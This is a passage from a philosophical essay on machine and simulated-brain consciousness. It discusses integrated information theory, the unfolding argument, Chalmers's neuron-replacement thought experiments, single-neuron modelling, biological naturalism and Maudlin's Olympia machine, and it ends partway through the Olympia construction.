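*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) attributes a more general explanation to Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch. They expect any ordinary digital computer to have a very low $\Phi$, because what each transistor does depends on only a tiny part of the machine. This can't be the whole explanation, because a typical neuron also receives direct signals from only a few thousand of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons. The arrangement of the connections must matter too.

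IIT allows several small units to count as one larger unit, which may take several updates to change state. Marshall and colleagues say that grouping the computer's components in this way still doesn't reproduce the simulated network's causal structure, which addresses the objection that their analysis looks at the computer in too much detail. They also describe a second simulated network, which follows a simple rule called Rule 110. The two networks have very different causal structures, but the computer's own structure hardly changes when it runs the second program.

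Engineers could in principle extend this design to simulate a network of any size. Findlay and colleagues conclude that a computer could reproduce our behaviour, possibly even by simulating our neurons, without reproducing our experience.

This conclusion depends on IIT, because nobody measured any experience. Without IIT, the study shows only that two systems can go through the same states even though their parts interact differently. Once every eight updates, the four registers match the network state by state, and they seem to meet Chalmers's conditions for implementing a computation. Someone who thinks the algorithm is enough for consciousness can accept the calculation and reject IIT.

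IIT also supports dfranke only in part. It implies that a perfect simulation can lack the experience, but it doesn't require a conscious machine to have the form of a human brain. Campero and colleagues classify IIT as an objection at Marr's implementational level, where physical causal structure matters. Tononi and Koch have said that an electronic device with connections and dynamics like the brain's would be conscious, but an emulation of a brain on an ordinary computer would not.

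The theory also counts some very simple systems as conscious. In *Giulio Tononi and Me* (2014), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that Tononi accepts this for a large square grid of XOR gates. Using an earlier version of the measure, Aaronson put $\Phi$ at about $\sqrt{n}$ for a grid of $n$ gates, so a million gates would score about 1,000. A grid that did nothing interesting would then be conscious, even though a computer that held a conversation could be unconscious. Aaronson thinks this is a reason to reject the theory. Tononi doesn't, and it would be hard to refute him without assuming that consciousness requires intelligence.

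### The unfolding argument

Adrien Doerig and three colleagues published a more general objection to IIT in 2019. It starts from the fact that a network with feedback can be "unfolded" into one without feedback.

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, give a simple example. A device has two parts, $x$ and $y$, and receives an input, $u$, at each step. Its output is the value of $x$. At each step, both values change together by a single rule:

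$$(x,\ y) \to (y,\ x \oplus u)$$

Part $x$ takes the old value of $y$, and $y$ takes the XOR (written $\oplus$) of the old $x$ and the input. If both parts start at 0 and the inputs are 1, 1 and 0, the device runs as follows:

| Time | Input | $x$ (output) | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | None | 1 | 1 |

The device uses the same two parts throughout, and each affects the other. To unfold it, an engineer builds a new pair of parts for every row, so that the values in each row determine the next row and nothing feeds back. This takes eight parts for the run above. The unfolded device gives the same outputs as the original for any three inputs, but its $\Phi$ is zero because influence runs in only one direction.

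The blog post *The unfolding argument* (2019) quotes the conclusion that theories based on causal structure are "either false or outside the realm of science". Scientists judge whether people are conscious mainly by what they say and do. Suppose someone replaced a person's brain with an unfolded version. It would report seeing red whenever the original did and respond identically in every experiment. According to IIT, the original is conscious and the replacement isn't. If we trust the replacement's reports, the theory is false. If we don't, no report could show whether the theory is right about it. Opening the two devices would reveal the difference in wiring, but not a difference in experience.

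Unfolding a human brain would be impractical because, with steps of a millisecond, a life of 80 years would need about 2.5 trillion copies of the entire network. But this doesn't refute Doerig and his colleagues' argument, which was about what could count as evidence.

Albantakis replies that the argument wrongly excludes first-person experience as evidence. Healthy adults can check that their own reports of seeing red go with an experience of red. Nobody has made this check for the unfolded replacement, so its reports don't have the same authority. On this view, scientists should test the theory on people and then extend it to other systems if it does well.

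This seems enough to show that IIT can be tested. For example, it implies that a silent neuron can still contribute to an experience if it could have fired, and that disabling the neuron would change the experience. But a functionalist who cares about counterfactual structure might predict the same thing, because disabling the neuron changes what the brain would have done. Computation and causal structure usually change together in a human brain, so evidence from people may not show which of them matters. In a computer simulation, the computation can stay the same while the causal structure differs.

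Hoel (2025) argues in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* that many theories based on function also fail to be both falsifiable and non-trivial. In an extreme case, a theory might count a system as conscious whenever it reported being conscious. No report could then conflict with the theory, so experiments on reports couldn't test it.

### Simulation, implementation and intrinsic realisation

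Kanai and Ma defend a form of computational functionalism that takes a system's internal causes seriously. They agree that being a simulation is not enough for consciousness, but deny that it rules consciousness out. They distinguish four relations between a machine and a brain:

- A machine simulates a brain if an observer interprets its states as representing the brain's states, as a forecaster interprets numbers as air pressure.
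- It implements the brain's computation if its physical states go through the corresponding transitions, whatever the relevant inputs and disturbances.
- It intrinsically realises that computation if, in addition, the states are real divisions in the machine, which affect what it does, and not groupings that an observer has imposed.
- It duplicates the brain if it also reproduces the relevant physical make-up, such as the cells and their chemistry.

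Kanai and Ma hold that consciousness requires the third relation but not the fourth. A simulated planet has no gravity in our world because it isn't a duplicate of a planet. But if consciousness depends on how a system is organised, a brain simulation could be conscious without duplicating a brain.

The extra condition is about where the states in the mapping come from. It is meant to exclude mappings like Putnam's for the rock, in which the divisions between states belong to the observer's code and not to the object. Kanai and Ma therefore ask what happens when someone interferes with a system's internal parts, as well as with its inputs. If $T_A^a$ is the rule for system A under an intervention $a$, and $a'$ is the matching intervention on system B, then the mapping $m$ must satisfy

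$$m(T_A^a(s)) = T_B^{a'}(m(s))$$

This is the earlier state-by-state test with interventions added, and it has to hold for readings of the internal parts too.

In the device with two parts, for example, if an experimenter holds $y$ at 1, $x$ will be 1 at every later step. In the unfolded version, no single part corresponds to $y$, so the experimenter would have to hold a different part at 1 in every row. Kanai and Ma conclude that the two devices have different internal organisation, even though their outputs always match. A look-up table that stores the right output for every series of inputs also fails, because nothing in it need correspond to $y$.

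A computational functionalist can therefore agree with supporters of IIT that an unfolded brain might not be conscious. But then the unfolding argument is a problem for the functionalist too. Kanai and Ma answer that the argument shows only that the two devices have equivalent outputs. They leave open whether a lasting part such as $y$ matters for consciousness, and we couldn't find out from reports, because both devices give the same reports.

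Kanai and Ma's main result is that if consciousness depends only on this kind of organisation, a machine with the same organisation as a brain has the same conscious properties. They admit that this follows almost directly from their definitions. They think the result is useful because critics can no longer dismiss a machine as a simulation and must identify something it lacks. dfranke could fairly ask them for a reason to believe that experience depends on organisation.

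The condition also leaves some of the ambiguity about computation unresolved. Shagrir's three-level gate computes AND if medium voltages count as 0, and OR if they count as 1. Both groupings seem to qualify as real divisions, because in each case the inputs' groups determine the output's group, even when someone sets the inputs by hand. Kanai and Ma acknowledge that one system can have several intrinsic descriptions at different levels of detail, and that they have no rule for choosing among them. They could always choose the most detailed one, but then the descriptions of two slightly different brains might not match.

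### Could a digital computer qualify?

Kanai and Ma say that whether a stored-program computer meets their condition depends on how its hardware and software are organised. They think a computer could realise the two-part device by keeping $x$ and $y$ in two memory cells and updating both by the rule. Changing the contents of either cell would then have the right effect on what followed.

The computer in Findlay's study is a harder case. If someone changes the register for P at the right moment, the simulation continues just as the network would if P had changed. But Kanai and Ma also count lesions as interventions. An experimenter can cut the network's connection from P to Q, but the computer has no such connection. To get the same effect, a programmer would have to change up to eight entries in the table. Needing many coordinated changes disqualified the unfolded device, so it may disqualify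 this computer too.

A brain simulation can instead store the strength of each connection as a separate number, as neuroscientists usually do, so that setting one number to zero cuts one simulated connection. Such a program would be a better candidate for having the brain's organisation than the table, though both could run on the same laptop. But the laptop may move a number from one memory cell to another during the run, so anyone who says the program has that organisation would have to explain why the number still counts as one lasting part of the system.

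Supporters of IIT would still object that the laptop's hardware is poorly integrated. Kanai and Ma reply that treating the hardware components as the basic units is itself an outsider's choice, and that the machine's own units might be combinations of components that no engineer would pick out. They partly overlook the work on larger units that Marshall and colleagues describe, although it covered only one small computer and doesn't rule out every unusual combination.

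The deeper disagreement is about IIT's rule that overlapping systems can't all be conscious. If a laptop's hardware and the simulated brain are two levels of one system, then under this rule experience can exist only at the level with the highest $\varphi_s$. Kanai and Ma think experience might exist at more than one level, in which case a simulated brain could be conscious whatever was true of the transistors. They don't claim to have refuted the rule. Without it, they would need another way to explain why a person has one mind, rather than one for the whole brain and another for the brain minus a single neuron.

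A neuromorphic computer, whose hardware imitates the brain's, might avoid much of this dispute. If each neuron had its own physical unit and each connection its own physical link, the machine could have the organisation that Kanai and Ma require without depending on a central processor. Marshall and colleagues have proposed modelling such a machine as it simulates a simple network, and calculating whether it forms one large complex or breaks up into small ones.

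## A brain replaced neuron by neuron

Engineers might one day make a machine with a separate physical unit for every neuron by starting with a living brain and replacing its cells one at a time. If each new part did the same job as the old cell, the person would behave as before throughout. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, asks what would happen to the person's experience along the way, and argues that it wouldn't change at all. (Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks.)

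### Organisational invariance

Chalmers uses the replacement to defend his principle of organisational invariance. According to this principle, if a system is conscious, any system with the same functional organisation at a fine enough grain has exactly the same kind of experiences.

A description of a system's functional organisation lists its components, the states each can be in, and the rules by which inputs and current states lead to the next states and to outputs. It leaves out what the components are made of. The grain of the description is "fine enough" if it determines how the system would behave in any situation, and a neuron-by-neuron description is probably sufficient. To have the same experiences, two systems with the same organisation must also be in matching states at the time, because your sleeping twin doesn't share your experiences.

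With this principle, Chalmers claims that the laws of nature rule out a silicon copy of a brain that feels nothing, although we can perhaps imagine one without contradiction. He leaves open whether experience is just organisation or something further that always accompanies it.

Some opponents think that a copy with the same organisation might feel nothing. Block imagined the population of China organised like the neurons of a brain, and found it bizarre to suppose this would create a group mind. Others think the copy might be conscious but see blue where the original sees red. Chalmers doesn't trust intuition here, since it is just as surprising that a mass of neurons is conscious. He offers a separate argument against each possibility.

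### Fading qualia

The argument against a copy that feels nothing runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a silicon copy of your brain, with the same organisation, has no experiences.
2. Surgeons replace one of your neurons with a chip that does the same local job. Tiny devices turn incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital ones for the chip, and turn its results back into electrical and chemical signals.
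3. The surgeons replace a neighbouring neuron. The two chips can now exchange digital signals directly, so the surgeons remove the converters between them.
4. They carry on until no neurons are left. Your organisation stays the same throughout, and so does your behaviour.
5. You had rich experiences at the start and have none at the end, so at some point they either vanished suddenly or faded away.
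6. Neither is plausible, so the supposition in step 1 is probably false.

If experience vanished suddenly, one neuron would make the difference between a full field of vision and nothing. Surgeons could switch your experience on and off by swapping that cell back and forth. Chalmers points out that no known fundamental law has a jump like this. The surgeons could also replace the cell in smaller pieces, until the difference came down to a few molecules.

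To show what is wrong with the idea of fading experience, he describes Joe, who is halfway through the series and watching a basketball game. Joe talks about the players' bright red and yellow shirts but sees only pale pink and murky brown. He complains about the noise but hears a distant rumble. Joe is conscious, attentive and perfectly rational, yet wrong about almost everything he is experiencing. When experience fades in ordinary life, as when we fall asleep, our abilities and judgements change too.

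Searle suggested that someone in Joe's position might know what was happening and want to cry out that he was going blind, but hear his own voice calmly describing a red object. Chalmers answers that the brain has no room for the new belief that he is going blind. Joe's remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done in the original brain, where they supported ordinary thoughts about basketball, and Searle surely doesn't think the chips hold the extra belief.

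Some blind patients insist that they can see, so people can be badly wrong about their own experience. But these patients have impaired reasoning, and Joe doesn't. The argument also differs from the puzzle about removing grains from a heap of sand until no heap is left. That puzzle depends on ignoring borderline cases, whereas Chalmers accepts that there could be degrees of experience and objects to what the intermediate cases would be like.

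The argument depends heavily on the claim that a rational, conscious being can't be as wrong as Joe. All our evidence for this claim comes from people with ordinary brains, in whom experience and function change together. Someone who thinks that experience depends on living neurons would expect it to change as surgeons replaced the neurons, even if function stayed the same. This view has a strange consequence, but it doesn't contradict any observation. Chalmers presents the argument as a reason to find his principle plausible, not as a proof.

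### Dancing qualia

The fading qualia argument doesn't rule out that the silicon copy sees blue where you see red. Your experience could shift gradually from red to blue during the replacement while staying vivid, and you would still notice differences between colours.

Chalmers therefore divides the replacement into ten stages, each covering a tenth of the brain. Red and blue are so different that at least one stage must change the experience enough that a person who had both versions could notice. Surgeons build a silicon version of that tenth and install it in your head as a backup, with a switch that puts either the neurons or the chips in control.

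You look at a red apple, and someone flips the switch. If the opponent is right, the apple now looks blue to you, and it turns red again when the switch goes back. The rest of your brain receives the same signals in either position, so you don't exclaim or even lose your train of thought, although the colours are "dancing" in front of you and you are paying full attention. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than Joe's mistakes. The argument also works against the claim that the copy feels nothing, since your experience would then jump between vivid and dull.

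He adds that the molecules in a normal brain change constantly. If experience depended on such details as well as on organisation, the colours we experience might be changing now without our being able to tell. An opponent can reply that a living cell normally replaces a molecule with another of the same type, which is a much smaller change than replacing the cell with silicon, but this reply requires a theory of which types matter.

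Chalmers himself lists some gaps in the argument. A copy that ran much faster or slower couldn't share a switch with your neurons, so he would have to change its speed before testing it. Dark red could still become very slightly darker, because you wouldn't expect to notice that. Colours at the edge of your vision might change while you attended to something else. The replaced part also can't be too large, because if it were half your brain, the switch might create a new person, who would have no reason to notice a change.

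Surgeons could in principle carry out the experiment. Chalmers predicts that the subject would report a constant shade of red, and says this evidence would be hard to dispute seriously. That seems too strong, because the chips are designed to keep the subject's behaviour the same. The subject would give the same report whether or not their experience of colour had changed.

### Cuda's homunculi

Chalmers acknowledges several earlier versions of the replacement story. In one, Cuda (1985) imagines many homunculi, or tiny people, who know a great deal about neurophysiology. Each has a device that can read and change a neuron's state.

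Cuda had a narrower aim than Chalmers. He was arguing against physicalists such as Searle, who reject functionalism because it implies that a brain simulator built from water pipes would be conscious. He says he isn't trying to prove functionalism, and he leaves dualist objections aside. Chalmers's principle is compatible with some forms of dualism, and it also addresses the possibility that a copy would have different experiences from the original.

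The homunculi make the story easier to accept because a homunculus can leave the neuron in place and control it, so nobody has to imagine a chip that handles the neuron's chemistry. But the homunculus still has to determine what state the neuron should enter next, as a chip would.

### How complicated is one neuron?

If no chip could do a neuron's job, no silicon brain could share your organisation. Chalmers accepts this and says that his principle would still hold, because it covers only systems that share it. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle is consistent with laws of nature under which only neurons and similar cells can have the organisation that consciousness requires. The principle could therefore be true without supporting the claim that silicon can have a mind.

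Research on single neurons gives some idea of what a chip would have to do. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell, a common type of neuron in the cortex. The model was based on a neuron from the part of a rat's cortex that deals with touch. The researchers fed the same random inputs to the model and to each network, and adjusted the network until it predicted when the model would fire, to the nearest millisecond.

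They began with a simpler textbook neuron, which adds up its inputs and fires when the total crosses a threshold. A network with a single hidden unit could imitate it. Imitating the pyramidal cell took a network of seven layers with 128 channels each. The published version of the study, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives five to eight layers.

Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, molecules whose response to a signal depends on the voltage around them. Because of these receptors, the effect of one input depends on nearby inputs. When the researchers removed them from the model, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

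Beniaguev and colleagues report an accuracy score of 0.9911 for the seven-layer network. This means that when one millisecond in which the cell fired and one in which it didn't were picked at random, the network gave the higher score to the one with the firing about 99.1% of the time. The network also accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the cell body's voltage, with a typical error of 0.71 millivolts.

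The number of layers isn't a direct measure of the neuron's complexity, because it also depends on the type of network. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, used the same simulated cell and designed a network whose units hold a slowly fading memory of earlier inputs. It needed far fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, to reach a score of about 0.991:

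| Network | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| Layered network of the kind Beniaguev used | About 10 million |
| LSTM, a standard network with memory | 266,000 |
| Leaky memory neuron | 53,000 |
| Leaky memory neuron that groups inputs into branches | 8,000 |

A chip could easily hold 8,000 numbers, so the electrical part of what a neuron does looks manageable. Human neurons may be harder to imitate, though. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* found that networks of a given size imitated human neurons from an upper part of the cortex less accurately than the equivalent rat neurons.

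These networks are also far from being replacement parts. They imitated a model of a cell, so they could be missing anything the model left out. The studies tested a fixed relation between inputs and outputs, whereas a real neuron's responses change as the animal learns. Small errors also add up, since a part that fired wrongly in just 0.2% of milliseconds would add about two stray spikes every second. Real neurons are unreliable too, but nobody has tested what happens when billions of imperfect parts replace them.

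### What the parts would have to copy

A neuron does more than send spikes to its neighbours. Suppose neuron A releases a chemical that drifts through the fluid between cells and, half a second later, makes neuron C fire less. A chip that replaced A but copied only its spikes would change C's behaviour, and eventually the person's. To prevent this, the chip would also have to release the chemical or, if C had been replaced by a chip too, send that chip a signal with the same effect.

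The same reasoning applies to electric fields. If the field around a group of active neurons affects when other neurons fire, that influence is part of the organisation, and the replacement has to reproduce it. Chalmers treats glial cells, the brain's non-neuronal cells, this way. If they play an important role, they count as components and the surgeons replace them too.

Metabolism is less straightforward because it keeps a neuron alive as well as affecting its firing. A chip, like a simulation, could reproduce the effect of low glucose on firing, but the chip isn't alive. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth lists metabolism, digestion and the circulation of blood as functions that necessarily involve a particular material property. He also suggests that electromagnetic fields, drifting transmitters and precise timing might give the brain functions that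 go beyond computation in Turing's sense.

Supporters of Chalmers can argue that a physical effect either makes some difference to the rest of the brain, in which case the replacement parts should reproduce that difference, or makes none, in which case removing it couldn't affect anything the person thinks or says. This is a good reply to someone who thinks that pointing to a neglected chemical is enough to refute the argument. It is less effective against someone who thinks that metabolism matters in itself, because they deny that consciousness has to show up as a difference in what the brain does.

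Step 3 of the fading argument deserves a closer look because someone who thinks that the chemistry matters can accept the first operation and object to the second. After the first operation, the brain still receives real chemicals from the chip. In the second, the surgeons remove the converters between two chips, which replaces a chemical signal with a digital one and preserves only its effect on the receiving chip.

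### Roles and realisers

Ned Block argued in a 2025 paper that most theories of consciousness address only computational roles and so leave out the possibility that the biological mechanisms carrying out those roles are also necessary.

SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?*, a blog post about the paper, explains that Block looks for a suitable realiser in the brain's chemistry. Chemical synapses allow one neuron to inhibit another, but Block admits some electrical synapses do too. Learning is another candidate, since in living brains it requires chemical synapses. He doesn't claim to have found the answer, and says if biology is crucial, we need a breakthrough to understand why.

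SelfAwarePatterns replies that any realiser also fills a causal role at a lower level. A synapse realises the role "inhibits the next neuron" through molecules that open when a transmitter binds to them, and opening when a transmitter binds is also a role. The dispute would then be about which level matters, and functionalists can choose a lower one. Block expects this reply and answers that if we keep going down, we eventually reach something that isn't computational.

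The reply shows that the line between role and realiser depends on the level of description, but not that the lower levels are irrelevant. If consciousness depends on roles at the level of individual molecules, a chip that copies only a neuron's inputs and outputs lacks some of those roles, and a functionalist would have to agree with Block that it isn't a good enough replacement. Functionalism would then be true, but it might rule out almost every material except living tissue as a basis for consciousness.

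Block's view has a difficulty too. If chips could match the neurons' roles without sharing the crucial realisers, the switch could change a person's experience without the person noticing. Someone who holds the view must either accept this or argue that such chips are impossible. SelfAwarePatterns also asks how a scientist would test for a realiser that made no difference to behaviour, and Block's distinction doesn't provide a test.

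### Living systems and "biological computation"

Seth defends a form of biological naturalism, the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He doesn't rely on a special life force, and he allows that life might not have to be carbon-based. He thinks an artefact could be conscious, but it may have to resemble living things more closely than conventional digital computers do.

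According to biological naturalism, the person at the end of Chalmers's series would be conscious only if the new parts amounted to a living system. Ordinary chips presumably wouldn't, so experience would have to disappear somewhere along the way. Replacing every neuron with artificial cells that took in energy and maintained themselves might preserve it.

The researchers Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru call their own position biological computationalism. Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026) presents it as a third option between computational functionalism and biological naturalism. They agree that the brain computes, but think that its computation differs from a digital computer's in three ways:

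- It combines separate events, such as spikes, with continuous changes in voltage and chemistry, each of which affects the other.
- It has no clean boundary between levels, so changing the "implementation" also changes the computation.
- The brain's limited energy supply shapes what it can represent and how it learns.

They conclude that in the brain "the algorithm is the substrate". This is close to the conclusion of the VHS and Betamax argument, but it rests on claims about brains rather than machines in general. They don't tie the algorithm to one material. A new kind of physical system could perform the right kind of computation if it combined continuous and discrete processes, linked them across scales and worked under real energy limits.

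Taken strictly, this view implies that no two people run the same computation, a problem it shares with other very detailed standards. To allow for other people and other materials, its proponents need a description that omits some of the physical detail, and a computational functionalist can then ask why a digital machine couldn't satisfy that description. They can answer that the description includes continuous processes and real energy limits, but they would still have to show that consciousness requires them, and calling these processes the brain's basic operations doesn't show that.

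In *Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025), SelfAwarePatterns likes the phrase "biological computation" but repeats the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau's question of why consciousness should need special ingredients when other things the body does, such as controlling movement, do not. This is a fair demand for evidence. But we can judge movement control entirely by how the limbs move, and the two sides disagree about whether we can judge consciousness in a similar way.

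### Does the brain have a software level?

In 2024, Euan McLean and Steven Byrnes debated a related question on LessWrong. McLean argued against the "practical" version of computational functionalism, which requires the brain to have something like a software level above its biophysics. McLean thought the brain probably doesn't have one.

His test for such a level was what he called causal closure. We can explain what a computer chip does by describing which transistors are charged and what inputs arrive, without following individual electrons, because their exact paths don't affect the result. The level of charges is therefore closed, or very nearly closed.

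McLean gave two reasons to doubt that a brain has a level like this. Engineers keep software and hardware separate so that programmers can understand one without worrying about the other, but brains evolved without programmers who needed that separation. Neuroscience also suggests that the brain's workings depend on much more than which neurons fire, including chemical processes inside and around the cells.

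Byrnes replied that causal closure is too strict. Some standard algorithms use random numbers. Markov chain Monte Carlo, for example, estimates a quantity by taking a long series of random steps. If the true answer is 8.00, one run might give 7.98 and another 8.01. Suppose the random numbers come from an instrument that measures the wind. To reproduce one run exactly, you would have to simulate the atmosphere, but the wind isn't part of the algorithm. Likewise, Byrnes argued, heat in the brain may nudge a train of thought. We would need to simulate every atom to predict that exact train of thought, but we could still describe the algorithm without them.

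McLean answered that he was worried about small-scale details that affect the brain systematically, not about random noise. If a program calls a certain function thousands of times, a description of the program that omits the function is a poor one. Omitting the seed for its random numbers does much less harm. He agreed that closure comes in degrees, and thought the brain's chemistry might be more like the function than the seed.

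McLean had also suggested that a level is incomplete if we can't replace the small-scale fluctuations with their average. Byrnes showed that this test fails, using the example of an estimate computed from random numbers between 0 and 1. Replacing each number with 0.5 might give 942 instead of 8, yet any other good source of random numbers would work. McLean accepted the counterexample.

By the end, their disagreement was narrower than it had first seemed. Besides spikes, Byrnes was willing to include gene expression, processes in a neuron's branches and the activity of glial cells wherever they do something systematic. He believed that people could eventually understand these processes and write code that does the same job. The remaining question, how much detail such code would need, is largely empirical.

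The single-neuron studies slightly support Byrnes. The simulated cell follows thousands of equations, but a network with 8,000 parameters can predict its spikes quite well, so most of the electrical detail seems to be compressible. The studies are much weaker evidence about the chemistry that worries McLean, because the simulated cell left out so much of it.

Another participant pointed out that consciousness is robust. People stay conscious through moderate changes in brain acidity, and some keep most of their abilities after losing an entire hemisphere. A mind that depended on vast numbers of exact details should be easier to disrupt. This counts against the idea that every detail matters, though a few robust biological details could still matter.

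Noise also affects Chalmers's argument. A chip can't reproduce a neuron's random fluctuations exactly, so a person with chips might say something slightly different from what they would have said with their original neurons. But those neurons could have fluctuated differently too. If each chip has the same chance of firing as the neuron it replaced, the person is no more likely to remark on a change than before, which seems to be enough for the argument to work.

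### From replacement parts to a program

Suppose that suitable chips exist, and that a person's experience couldn't change drastically without the person noticing. Then a brain of silicon parts, connected as the neurons were, would have the same experiences as the original. This is a strong result, but it applies to a device in which each neuron has a physical replacement, all the replacements work at the same time, and signals arrive through real eyes and ears.

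A program on a conventional computer instead simulates the neurons one at a time, storing each result in memory before moving on to the next. If a single processor took a billionth of a second for each of 86 billion neurons, it would need 86 seconds to update the whole brain once. A simulation in steps of a millisecond would therefore run 86,000 times slower than the brain. Nobody could connect a program this slow to a living brain with a switch, so Chalmers's test would require a much faster computer.

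Aides reports in *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia* that Chalmers wants to go further and holds that the right kind of computation will have a mind on any machine equivalent to a Turing machine. One way to get from the silicon brain to a program is to merge its chips. Engineers replace two neighbouring chips with one fast chip that does both jobs in turn and keeps a separate record for each. They repeat this until a single processor does everything.

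After each merger, the rest of the brain receives the same signals as before, so the person would notice nothing. But a merger changes more than the material, because two parts that used to act on each other directly now take turns on the same hardware. Whether this preserves their organisation depends on whether two records in memory count as two components. Supporters of integrated information theory would say that the mergers could destroy the experience even if replacing the neurons with chips had not.

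A defender of simulated minds could use the switch again, this time between two separate chips and one merged chip, and argue that experience couldn't change unnoticed here either. But a much cruder replacement would pass the same test. A look-up table that stored the correct outgoing signals for every possible history of signals into the colour-processing part of your brain would be far too large to build. If someone could switch it in, though, the rest of your brain would carry on as before and you would still call the apple red. Many functionalists doubt that a look-up table could have experiences. If they are right, noticing no change doesn't by itself show that a replacement has preserved everything that matters, and the defender needs a separate reason to think that merging chips is harmless.

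## A brain computed on paper and a brain replayed from a record

If a single processor can do the work of every neuron in turn, so could a person with a pencil. In 2010 a user of the forum LessWrong argued from this that a simulated brain would not be conscious.

### Simone on paper

In the participant's thought experiment, a very powerful computer simulates the brain of a woman called Simone, atom by atom. Through the part of the simulation that deals with hearing, programmers ask whether she still feels conscious, as she did in her biological body. The real Simone would say yes, so an accurate simulation will too. Until then, the author had thought we should believe her.

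But the computer only turns very long strings of zeros and ones into other strings. A clerk with enough time, pencils and paper could do the same calculations by hand and get the same "yes". The author could not believe that the paper Simone was conscious. Since the two versions did not seem to differ in any important way, the author stopped believing the electronic Simone too.

One of Bostrom's estimates, for a much less detailed simulation than the clerk's, is $10^{16}$ operations for each second of brain activity. Even at that level of detail, a clerk doing one operation per second would take about 320 million years to work out one second of Simone's life.

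The author's main reason was that pencil marks have meaning only to the people who read them, so it would be magic if writing the right ones created a mind. The author also suspected that people who believe in simulated minds picture a moving image of a brain, with impulses travelling from one neuron to the next. A real computer performs logical operations in scattered places that need not be linked as neurons are. Someone might even interpret its digits as a weather forecast for a city that doesn't exist. The author guessed that consciousness requires a certain physical pattern of energy flow.

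Several people replied that the paper version was the same process, only slower. One imagined speeding it up until Simone spoke at a normal speed, with the clerk invisible and vast streams of paper dividing, joining and shifting. Others pointed out that it is just as hard to believe that blobs of protein create a mind by exchanging electrical impulses, yet they do. These replies give us a reason to distrust our intuitions about paper, but no reason to think that the paper Simone is conscious. As for the weather forecast, Chalmers's conditions for implementation are meant to exclude arbitrary readings of that kind.

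Another commenter thought that paper was worse than electronics, because a voltage in a computer forces the next gate to respond, while a pencil mark doesn't force a clerk to do anything. Each simulated event leads to the next only if the clerk is willing to continue, and no human would continue for that long. This is a good reason not to rely on human clerks, but a machine that read and wrote pencil marks could be as reliable as a chip. Even a human clerk preserves the program's counterfactual structure, the facts about what would have happened otherwise, as long as they follow the rules. If a simulated neuron had been silent, the clerk would have written different numbers on the next sheet.

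The author later conceded, in a note added to the post, that the argument might be a mistake. The argument had rejected functionalism because its consequences seemed too weird to be true, which is a weak reason. The author also called the argument a rehash of Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters and produces sensible answers. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

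In *Computation and Consciousness*, Maudlin (1989) rejects arguments of this kind, although he agrees with Searle's conclusion. If the man in the room follows a program for having a toothache, we wouldn't expect his own tooth to hurt. Any pain the program produced would belong to a separate mind, which would depend on his calculations as his own mind depends on his neurons. Maudlin has no idea how water in pipes could give rise to a toothache, but he finds neurons just as puzzling. He also accepts that a machine might take one step every thousand years and spend most of the time in between in pieces. He finds it odd that such a machine could be conscious, but doesn't count that as an objection.

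### A brain that replays its own history

A commenter on the Simone post described a different experiment. An electronic brain has vivid experiences of colours and sounds while a log records every change in every artificial neuron. Engineers then build a second brain with the same arrangement of neurons, but each neuron ignores the signals that reach it and follows its own part of the log.

Suppose that neuron C in the first brain fires only if A and B have both just fired. In the recorded run, they did. In the second brain, C fires at the same moment, but only because its log contains an instruction to fire then:

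| | What happens | What would have happened if A had been silent |
|---|---|---|
| **First brain** | A and B fire, then C fires | C would have been silent |
| **Second brain** | A and B fire, then C fires | C would have fired anyway |

The two brains therefore have the same history but differ in what would have happened if conditions had been different. Campero and colleagues cite the philosopher Colin Klein, who points out that a videotape of his life could go through the same sequence of states without performing a computation, let alone having a mind.

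In another version, someone simulates a whole community and records everything that one inhabitant, Mary, thinks and does. On a second run, the computer inserts the recording instead of calculating Mary's part. Her neighbours notice nothing, because they say the same things as before and her recorded replies still fit. If one of them asked her a different question, though, the recording would still give her original answer.

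A functionalist can say that the replayed brain is not conscious because its neurons no longer play their causal roles. Maudlin gives this answer to a story by Arnold Zuboff, in which scientists disconnect a brain's neurons, fit each one with a cartridge that stimulates it at the right moments, and scatter them across the universe. Each neuron still fires when it would have fired in the intact brain, so the case is a problem for anyone who thinks that experience depends only on which neurons fire and when. But with the cartridges in place, a neuron would fire even if the neurons that once triggered it had stayed silent. The neurons are therefore no longer running the brain's program, and a computationalist can deny that they are having an experience.

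This answer makes experience depend on what would have happened as well as what did happen. Maudlin thinks computationalists can't accept this, and he designed a machine to show why.

### A machine called Olympia

Maudlin argues that three claims can't all be true:

- **Sufficiency.** For every kind of experience, there is a program and an input such that any machine running that program on that input has the experience.
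- **Necessity.** A system can have the experience only if it is performing a computation that isn't trivial.
- **Supervenience.** What a system experiences at a given time depends only on its physical activity at that time, so an object that has no effect on the system makes no difference.

The first is a precise form of computational functionalism.

Maudlin looks for the laziest machine that meets the first condition. He builds it in five steps:

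1. Start with Klara, a clockwork Turing machine that runs the right program. Klara's tape is a row of water troughs, in which a full trough stands for 1 and an empty one for 0. At each step, her current state and the contents of one trough determine whether she fills or empties it, where she goes next and what state she enters.
2. Choose one run that is supposed to produce, say, a toothache. Rearrange the troughs so that Klara visits them from left to right. If she has to return to a trough, put another one at the later position and join the two with a pipe, so that they fill and empty together.
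3. Build a simple arm that carries a hose along the row. Place rods and barriers along its path so that it fills and empties the same troughs as Klara would.
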